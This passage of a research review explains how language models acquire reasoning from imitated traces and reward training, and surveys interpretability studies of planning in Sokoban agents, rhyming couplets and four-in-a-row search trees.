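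When the researchers told the student that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and corrected only 6% of its incorrect ones. After a neutral request to review its answer, it abandoned 6% of the correct ones. A solver that could check its work would have kept more of its correct answers when challenged. The student could write the phrases that accompany revision, but it had learned little about when to revise, and its training text contained few examples of this.

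In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) ran another small experiment on which parts of a trace a student attends to. They were developing a way to make traces less useful to anyone who copies a model without permission, and they wanted to know whether a student inherits *thought anchors*, sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace. Many of these are plans or doubts, such as "Maybe I can calculate this in decimal". To identify them, the researchers found attention heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, then measured how much attention each sentence received from those heads.

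A teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion each ranked the sentences in 128 of the teacher's traces. On mathematics problems, the correlation between their rankings rose from 0.70 before the student was trained to 0.78 afterwards, and the average number of sentences shared by their top fives rose from about 2.5 to 2.9. On general knowledge questions, the correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.71.

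Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's anchors. However, they tested only one pair of models, and the two largely agreed before the student had seen any traces. Familiarity with the teacher's style might also increase the agreement, and training a second student on shuffled traces could help to test this. Attention to a sentence also doesn't prove that the student uses it as the teacher does.

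### Old skills or a new format?

Students could gain from traces in two ways. They may learn when and how to use steps they could already perform, such as trying another method when a calculation makes no progress. Or they may learn the format of a good trace (its length, headings and phrases) without connecting it to the problem.

The small amount of training needed supports the first explanation. A few thousand traces are unlikely to teach a model much new mathematics, but they may be enough to change how it uses what it knows. Li and colleagues also let the original model answer each problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any answer was correct. On a set of olympiad problems, the trained student solved about as many with one answer as the original model did with between 2 and 16. Models that rarely found a solution in several attempts also gained little from traces. With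 eight attempts, Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of the olympiad problems, and training barely improved it.

The student still had to learn to settle on one answer without the outside judge that the original model needed to pick out its correct answer. Part of the gain may come from having room for several attempts in a single trace, as with the recorded searches in Countdown. The results for shuffled steps suggest that these attempts have to build on one another.

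In chemistry, too, the benefit depended on what a student could already do. Aneesh and colleagues gave the same traces to a newer model with 27 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 79.0%. On reactions that form a ring containing atoms other than carbon, this student scored 42.7%, whereas the smaller one solved none. The larger student also outperformed Kimi K3, which scored 57.4% when it couldn't see the product. But the patent data often omit the reagent that drives a reaction. In those cases, Kimi K3 tended to answer that nothing would happen, while the students had learned from the recorded products that a reaction usually occurs.

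A change in format alone can also raise a student's score, so a higher score after distillation does not always mean that the student reasons better. Before training, the larger chemistry student finished its reasoning within 16,384 tokens in only 41% of cases, and it was right in 54% of those. By copying short explanations, it learned to reach an answer in a few hundred tokens.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations more directly by making one step false in some of a student's half-finished solutions and leaving the others unchanged. A student that has learned when to backtrack should do so much more often after a false step, while one that has learned only a format should write "wait" about as often in both cases. A student that backtracks mainly in response to errors would also be a better starting point for later training by reward.

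Tests outside the training domain give mixed results. After training on R1's traces, Li and colleagues' student model dropped from 42.3% to 33.7% on school mathematics problems in several languages, even though it had become much better at competition problems. Difficulty with language or answer format could explain the drop, but if the student had learned a generally better way of solving problems, that should have helped. In Hu and colleagues' study, all six students of R1 did better than the corresponding chat models on syllogisms, but on the stories about everyday situations, three did better and three did worse.

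In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared answers with traces more systematically on new tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. They also tested it on other benchmarks, including 2WikiMultiHopQA, which contains similar questions from a different source, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

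| Training on MuSiQue | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 51.6% | 62.3% |
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6% | 52.1% | 62.7% |
| The student's traces, revised and selected | 58.4% | 68.6% | 64.0% |

Training the model on answers produced a large gain on MuSiQue but losses on other tests, as one would expect if it had learned heuristics that suit one benchmark. Training it on its own traces produced a smaller gain but no losses on the other tests. For the last row, another model corrected the student's drafts against the passages, and the researchers kept versions from which the untrained student could recover the right answer. They also gave the final answer extra weight in training, so the better traces may not account for the whole improvement.

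The student could already write the reasoning steps in its own traces, so its gain from training on them fits the view that training changes how a model uses existing skills. The revised traces included help from another model, and the gains from them transferred much better to the similar questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA than to QuALITY. This is some evidence that the student learned a method that works on new questions of the same kind. But a model trained only on answers may also stop writing out its steps, which would hurt it wherever it needs them, so part of the advantage of traces could come from preserving the student's habit of reasoning in writing.

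## What reward adds to imitation

A student model that imitates reasoning traces learns to assign them high probability, whether or not they lead to a right answer. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own attempts and makes those that score well more likely. It therefore favours methods that find answers over text that only looks like a solution.

### How reward strengthens an attempt

In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do the scoring by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code on test cases. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. One round of training has three steps:

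- The model writes several attempts at the same problem, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities.
- The checker gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The training program compares each reward with the average for that problem and adjusts the weights to make better attempts more probable and worse ones less so.

In GRPO, a common version, the adjustment for attempt $i$ is proportional to its *advantage*

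$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the problem. Suppose that a model tries eight times to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7 and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. Training then pushes up the probability of every token in the correct attempt, including any "no, go back" on the way. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the puzzle.

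The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, but the reward can still favour one way of reasoning over another. If a model backtracks in 20% of its attempts, and 50% of those succeed compared with 2% of the others, then 86% of its correct attempts contain backtracking. Training will therefore make backtracking more common. If the model never backtracks, the reward can't reinforce backtracking.

### Two models and the same number puzzle

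Kanishk Gandhi, who had led the work on recorded searches in Countdown, later used the game to study this dependence. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave identical reward training to two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The two models started out about equally bad at the game. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30, when its answers also became much longer.

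The researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' answers. One of their puzzles, making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, can illustrate all of them:

- *Verification* checks a result, for example by noting that 30 + 4 is 34 and not 32.
- *Backtracking* drops an approach that isn't working and tries another.
- *Subgoal setting* breaks the problem into smaller steps, such as making 8 first.
- *Backward chaining* starts from the target. Since 32 is 8 × 4, the other three numbers have to make 8, which they do as 30 − 25 + 3.

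Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before the reward training, and its gains coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking. To test whether the behaviours caused the gains, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama to imitate 1,000 Countdown traces containing them, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been prompted to write. After this *priming*, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen when given the same reward training.

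Priming on traces with the same behaviours but wrong final answers worked just as well. However, many of the steps were probably correct, as in Li and colleagues' wrong-answer traces, and the checker's rewards later trained the model towards correct answers. The result therefore shows that reward can teach a model to answer correctly if its attempts already have the right form, not that correctness is unimportant. Extra length didn't help by itself. Llama primed on empty traces, or on placeholder tokens of the same length as the real traces, again reached only 30% to 35%.

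The reward changed the mix of behaviours the model had copied. In the version of Llama primed on all four behaviours, backtracking and verification increased while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. In the chemistry experiment, by contrast, imitation led the student to backtrack about as rarely as its teacher, whether or not that helped.

Llama could also acquire the behaviours from text that wasn't about Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification were infrequent in collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that contained the behaviours, had another model rewrite them as questions with thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this material. After reward training, it matched Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of similar text without the behaviours improved little.

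These controls are good evidence that the behaviours cause the gains in Countdown, though only for two small models and one game. They don't show that a model backtracks for the right reason, because training may have rewarded only the phrase, as the blog post *Learning to search* points out. Late in training, Qwen mostly stopped writing comments such as "too high" and just tried one solution after another until it reached the target. It must still have detected when a result matched, so at least part of the evaluation had moved from the trace into the forward pass.

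### More attempts at the same problem

A month after that study appeared, a team at Tsinghua University questioned whether reward training gives models any new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after the training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

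$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, a single attempt will probably fail, but 256 attempts will include at least one success 92% of the time. A model can therefore improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems.

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
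| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, the harder Omni-MATH and the easier MATH-500. The base model has had no reward training.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
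|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME when given up to 1,024 attempts at each. A reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On two of the problems, the base model gave high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach but adds no new ones, and that current methods narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They contrast this with distillation, where a student of DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

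The narrowing is less consistent than this summary suggests. The paper also compared six reward algorithms. Models trained with three of them slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and models trained with all six did so on MATH-500. The clearest losses in these experiments came with longer training.

Pass@256 also counts correct answers reached by luck. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found at least one valid chain of thought for most of those the base model had solved. But one of the two responses they print as correct contains two mistakes. In a problem about what the 900 residents of a town own, the model gets 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024, and 805 for another that should be 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one sum from the other, so it still gets the right answer, 73. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable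 Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a success only if the chain of thought is correct too, and argues that by this standard reward does promote correct reasoning.

The same response also supports the other side of the dispute. Earlier in the response, the base model calculates a negative number of residents, writes that this is impossible and starts again. It had therefore acquired some ability to react to a contradiction before it received any reward.

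### Why rare solutions disappear

A falling pass@256 does not prove that a model has learned nothing new, because gains on some problems can be hidden by losses on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why losses are likely. The rate at which pass@k rises with $p$ is

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

When $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.1%, pass@256 rises about 198 times as fast as $p$, but when $p$ is one in eight, it hardly rises at all. Training typically uses eight attempts per problem, so a problem with even one success probably has a pass@256 close to 100% already. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but hardly pass@256. It also makes the model's attempts more alike and less likely to include the rare solution to some other problem. In one run, training from epoch 5 to epoch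 20 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these gains could be chance. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of solving it in a fresh set of 256 without further training. Their other experiment is more convincing, because pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Such training has no correct attempts to copy, so it presumably works by making the failed ones less probable.

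Two papers help reconcile the conflicting results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves, where training can settle on a wrong approach before finding a correct one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that if the losses extend to these hard problems, the base model must overtake the trained one at large $k$, and that otherwise it need not. This would explain both the results of Yue's team and a study in which prolonged training kept the trained model ahead.

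### New combinations of old steps

The two sides also mean different things by "new". A language model gives almost any text some probability, so no solution is strictly outside its range, but some are so unlikely that in practice no one would ever see them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving individual steps can bring such solutions within reach, because the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. For example, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time has a 3% chance of solving a 40-step problem at least once in 256 attempts. If reward on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model solves the 40-step problem in 13% of attempts, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

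It is less clear whether reward can also teach a model to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that it can, based on tests with functions that transform strings of characters. For example, a model that can reverse a string and can add an x to the end might have to do both, turning "abc" into "cbax". But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reward training usually failed on problems that required both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

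*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the difference may depend on earlier imitation. Training with reward on problems that chained three to five parts substantially improved models that had previously imitated solutions to two-part problems, but didn't improve models that had only seen the parts separately. Reward extended the skill of combining steps to longer chains but didn't create it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise found, in an experiment that controlled all the training text, that models needed a small amount of exposure to an unfamiliar context before reward helped them there.

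*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes a consensus that reward mostly makes success more frequent where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of what the model can do. This seems right for the models tested so far, but most of them are small by current standards, and that limit may shift with much more reward training.

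There is still little evidence from inside the networks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits the view that reward mainly changes how a model uses the abilities it already has. It doesn't rule out that the model learned to search better, since that might only require responding differently to the same error signals.

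### Plans learned without demonstrations

Language models are trained with reward only after a great deal of imitation, but reward can be studied alone in the box-pushing game Sokoban. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of agent called DRC that learns the game without recorded solutions or a built-in program for predicting the effects of its moves. Its network runs its three layers three times for every move and carries its activations over to the next move, which allows more step-by-step computation than a single pass through three layers.

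Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent on 250 million moves and then looked for plans in its activations. They trained simple probes to predict, for every square on the board, whether the agent would later push a box from that square, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own path. The probes were far more accurate when given the agent's activations than when given the board alone, and the predicted pushes usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 more passes through its layers.

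To check that the agent uses these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route to the goal, where the agent normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns instead.

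| Route changed | Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The intervention specified only the first step of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. In Bush and colleagues' examples, the agent's internal plan changed along with its behaviour. This goes further than the chess experiments, which did not redirect a whole plan.

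Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation FAR.AI studied similar agents in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found plans that predicted moves about 50 steps ahead. Their agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Each move slightly reduces the agent's reward, so circling increases the total only if the extra computation leads to a better solution.

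Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. Certain parts of the network, which they call path channels, hold a grid of values for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box or the agent should leave it in that direction. The network builds a plan as follows:

- It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
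- It extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
- If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers removed the stored values from the path channels, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the remaining channels. They also used their understanding of the algorithm to extend it to larger boards. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they increased the path-lengthening weights by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

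This agent generates candidate paths, tests them against obstacles and changes its plan based on the result, which makes it a clearer case of search than the chess networks or the graph models. Taufeeque and colleagues call it an example of a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The claim is weakest on the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. The values in the path channels work somewhat like a score for each move, but they don't include a penalty for longer paths. The agent usually prefers short paths, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner.

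The search can handle targets anywhere on the board, but nobody has shown that it would work for another kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes off the targets. The network's design also suits the game because the network applies the same local rules to every square, as in the maze experiments of Yang and colleagues. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

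### What imitation had already supplied

Training agents to play Sokoban has shown that a network can learn to search from reward alone, so imitation isn't necessary in principle. Learning language this way is much harder. A Sokoban agent chooses among four directions, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers. Practically all of them are nonsense, so a model that picked tokens at random would almost never earn a reward. Yue and colleagues make a similar point. Training on text makes successful attempts frequent enough to reward, but it also keeps the model close to the kinds of attempt it already makes.

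In current language models, imitation seems to supply most of the components of reasoning, such as checking a sum or abandoning an approach. Reward determines which of them the model keeps, how often it uses them and how reliably it carries them out. This contribution is substantial because a model that can backtrack but does so at random will solve few hard problems. Reward can also improve performance on new problems, not just make one stored solution more likely, because each Countdown puzzle uses new numbers and a habit that helps solve one can help solve others.

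This division can't be exact for a model such as Qwen. Outsiders don't know everything in its original training text, which could include solutions written by models that had learned from reward. If so, some of the backtracking Qwen showed at the start might imitate behavior that reward had produced in those models.

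## Looking for search inside language models

The planning algorithm in the Sokoban agents was fairly easy to recognise because the network holds grids of values that match the squares of the board. A language model's activations have no such layout, so if it searches for a word, a proof step or a move, nobody knows in advance which activations would represent the options or how.

### Why search is hard to detect

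*Searching for Search* points out that chess masters remember common groups of pawns as single units, so they have fewer possibilities to consider. A network could compress its options in a similar way, and the more it compresses them, the harder they are to distinguish from noise. A search that starts with a problem's constraints is also easy to miss. For example, anyone planning a long trip will probably have to book a flight and get to an airport, whatever the destination. A researcher who looked only for complete routes would overlook this part of the planning.

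Probes have a different weakness. Researchers can use the activations of the chess program AlphaZero to predict how safe the king is, but their probe might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, which is strongly correlated with king safety. Even if the network does represent king safety, it may not use it to choose a move. Causal interventions can test whether it does, but they are hard to do cleanly. For example, it is hard to make a network treat 2 + 2 as 5 without damaging the rest of its arithmetic.

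A negative result is ambiguous too. If a probe finds no candidates, the network may not have any, or it may store them in a form that this type of probe can't detect.

A definition of search broad enough to cover tree search, gradient descent and binary search gives researchers hardly any idea what to look for. Tree search keeps many options open, gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single one, and binary search starts with all of them and discards half at every step. A network with a fixed number of layers may also approximate search with a series of heuristics that share no single objective. It is more practical to look for the parts of a search separately, such as generating candidates, evaluating them and revising the choice.

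### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, while it completed a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised the line and chosen a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or chosen the last word first and written a line that leads to it.

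To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce part of the model's computation using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at any moment. They traced which features influenced which others and arrived at the following account:

- At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" become active.
- At the line break, these activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit".
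- During the second line, the "rabbit" features promote comparisons, which makes the word "like" more probable.
- At the end of the line, they promote "rabbit" itself.

Interventions in the original model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, injecting "green" had an effect only at the line break.

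The experiment provides good evidence for three parts of a search. The model represents more than one candidate, it has a target (the rhyme sound), and it looks ahead, because the planned word affects the words before it. The experiment provides much less evidence that the model evaluates the candidates. The rhyme sound might simply activate every word associated with it, while "carrot" further activates "rabbit". The model would then use the most active word without comparing any candidate against the target. The result for "green" also counts slightly against evaluation, since "green" doesn't rhyme with "light". A process that checked its candidates should have rejected the word, unless the injection was strong enough to override the check.

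Lindsey and colleagues also don't report the model rejecting a candidate because it fits badly and trying another. "Habit" replaced "rabbit" only because the researchers had suppressed "rabbit". They found planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or their features may have missed the plan. They say their tools give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

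### Open models plan in different places

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so other researchers have used models with public weights. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) began with a much shorter plan. To complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". They count this as planning only if a representation of the later word both causes that word and affects the words before it. Predicting a later word from the activations is not enough, because a probe could also predict the output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the program doesn't plan.

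Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the largest of five tested, chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the errors. The two middle-sized models also had such features, but far fewer were active when the models chose the wrong article.

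Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and at the end of lines with another, such as "-ight", and used the difference to build a *steering vector*:

$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ight}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ing}})$$

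They then added $s$ to the model's activations at the end of a line that rhymes with "-ing". Google's Gemma2 9B normally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the middle of the line.

To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word had the original rhyme more often than by chance. The rest of the second line must therefore have led towards that rhyme.

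Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical about couplets. By changing rhyme features, they got the larger Qwen3 models to produce a new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the words before the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept both the first line and the intervention in place while the model chose the last word, which could have hidden a small contribution from the middle of the line. Both teams agree that planning gets stronger in larger models.

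Claude plans its rhyme at the line break, but not all models do. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from activations at that point. The probes did well in the largest models of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the rhyme to the other couplet's in up to 63% of completions. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models still rely on the last word of the first line. The probe results alone would have suggested that all three models plan at the line break.

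Ma and Rui also show that testing attention heads one at a time can give a misleading negative result. They looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, and replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. But replacing the outputs of the five heads that attended most to the rhyme word together changed the rhyme in 46% of completions.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the Claude finding replicates in two very small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July 2026 correction limits this claim. An injected rhyme word takes effect at a single token, as in Claude, but that token is the last one before the model writes the rhyme. The same intervention has no effect at the line break. The table compares the four studies that tested where an intervention changes the rhyme.

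| Study | Models | Where the intervention works |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Last word of the first line; also clearly at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70 billion parameters | Last word of the first line; also at the line break in Gemma-3-27B |
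| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Last token before the rhyme word |

Jacopin argues that early layers determine the answer in these small models and that no later layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. If that is true of larger models too, it would be evidence against revision within a forward pass. So far the claim is based on one researcher's experiments with two small models.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training on text may do little to encourage planning. As in the star-shaped graphs of Bachmann and Nagarajan, a model that fails to anticipate "accountant" incurs a slightly higher loss on the word "an", but the training text then supplies "an" and the model can continue as if it had planned. A model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from the wrong article, so this kind of training may encourage more planning.

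### Comparing candidates without writing

None of the rhyme studies tests whether a model can work out how good each of several options is and pick the best. An informal experiment with two models from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, tested this with lists such as the following:

- A: position 2 in the list 3, 2, 1
- B: position 0 in the list 2, 1, 3
- C: position 1 in the list 2, 3, 1

The model had to say which option has the largest digit at the given position, counting from zero. The digits are 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is C. This is a very simple search that compares the values of a few candidates and chooses the highest.

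Both models did best when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer with a single letter, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came before or after the list. GPT-4-turbo had some success when the instructions came first, probably because it could calculate each value while reading that option and then compare the results. When the instructions came after the list, it had to do everything from memory over the last few tokens, and it failed.

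A plausible reason for this difference is that a network can't reuse a circuit within one forward pass at one token, so it would need three copies of the evaluating circuit to assess three remembered candidates at once. If each candidate has its own token, the same weights can process them all in turn.

However, the models also had great trouble finding a single digit from memory, even with nothing to compare, so they could have failed at looking up the values rather than at comparing them. The experiment took one day, used untuned prompts, and provides little evidence about current models. It also doesn't show that transformers can't compare candidates in parallel. The graph networks of Saparov and colleagues learned to do so, though only from hundreds of millions of examples. If learning to compare candidates internally takes this many examples, we should expect language models to do much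 of their searching in writing.

### Search trees from a board game

Written reasoning is easier to inspect, though a long trace rarely lists the options in order. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) converted reasoning traces from the game four-in-a-row into search trees. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is much less common online than chess, so models are less likely to rely on remembered positions.

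The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 whose full traces they could read. They had GPT-5 turn each trace into a tree of every move the model considered and the replies it mentioned. If a model wrote that it could play on square X, that the opponent would block at Y or Z, and that W was another option, the tree would have two first moves, X and W, with two replies under X. A person also built trees for 140 of the traces. GPT-5's trees were identical to the human ones in 75% of these cases, and most of the others differed by only one move.

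Models with larger trees won more games. A single model, GPT-OSS-120B, also searched more and played better at a higher reasoning effort. The extra deliberation must have caused that improvement, because the weights were the same.

The language models' search trees were shallow, with their deepest lines averaging between 1.0 and 3.5 moves, depending on the model and counting each player's turn as one move. An earlier study of people playing the same game estimated that they look four to six moves ahead, and that stronger players look further. Because a person's search tree can't be read directly, that study inferred depth by fitting a mathematical model to people's choices. The language models' figures count only the moves they wrote down. This difference in method could explain part of the gap.

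Among the language models, breadth predicted winning better than depth did. In a regression that included both, the number of first moves a model considered significantly predicted its win rate (coefficient 0.075), while the coefficient for depth was indistinguishable from zero (−0.015). However, models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and 14 models are too few to separate the two effects reliably. None of the models searched as deeply as people apparently do, so greater depth might still help them.

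### Do models act on the moves they foresee?

Chen and colleagues then asked whether the deeper parts of a tree affect the choice of move. They gave each position $s$ a score $h(s)$ based on features such as three pieces in a row, and combined it with the scores of the positions that might follow. When the opponent is about to move, the value is

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\min_{s'}V(s')$$

where $s'$ ranges over the positions after each reply in the trace. When it is the model's own turn, the minimum becomes a maximum. A position with no recorded continuation keeps its own score. The number $\gamma$ says how much weight later positions receive, from 0 for none to 1 for a decision based entirely on the ends of the lines.

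Suppose move A leads to a position with a score of 5, but a reply recorded in the trace lowers the score to −10. Move B leads to a score of 3, and its worst recorded reply lowers that to 2. A has a value of $5-15\gamma$ and B a value of $3-\gamma$. A player who ignores the replies ($\gamma = 0$) chooses A, and one with $\gamma$ above one seventh chooses B.

When Chen and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ to the actual moves, it came out near zero for all 13 models with enough usable trees. When only one of the two extreme rules predicted the move, it was the rule that ignored later positions 1,236 times and the rule that used the whole tree 512 times. An earlier study had found the reverse for people.

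The scoring method may exaggerate this difference. $h(s)$ already counts the opponent's threats, so a model that avoids a move because the move loses at once can look as if it ignored the opponent's reply. The trees may also be uneven, with the model exploring its preferred move in more depth and listing several dangerous replies to it. Those replies lower the move's value under the whole-tree rule, while a move the model barely explored keeps its original score. The rule could then predict the model's moves badly even if the model had used its analysis sensibly.

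A causal intervention on three of the models avoids the scoring problem. The researchers deleted paragraphs from a trace and had the model choose its move again. The table shows how often the move changed.

| Paragraphs removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision only | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the main alternative | 0.0% to 1.2% |
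| Final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5% to 4.5% |

The written analysis of the chosen move clearly matters, but deleting only the part that looks further ahead makes hardly any difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead but don't act on it.

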